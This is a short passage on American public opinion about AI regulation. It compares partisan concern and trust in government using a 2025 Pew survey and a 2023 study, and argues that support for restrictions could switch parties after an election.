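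Concern about AI had not split along party lines by 2025. In Pew's survey that June, 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. However, 54 per cent of Republicans trusted the government, then under Trump, to regulate AI well, compared with 36 per cent of Democrats. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which analysed a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans, found that people who trusted the government more were more likely to support slowing AI down or banning some advanced systems, while people who trusted AI companies were less likely to. If trust in government depends on which party is in power, support for a restriction could shift from one party's voters to the other's after an election, even if both remain equally concerned about AI.
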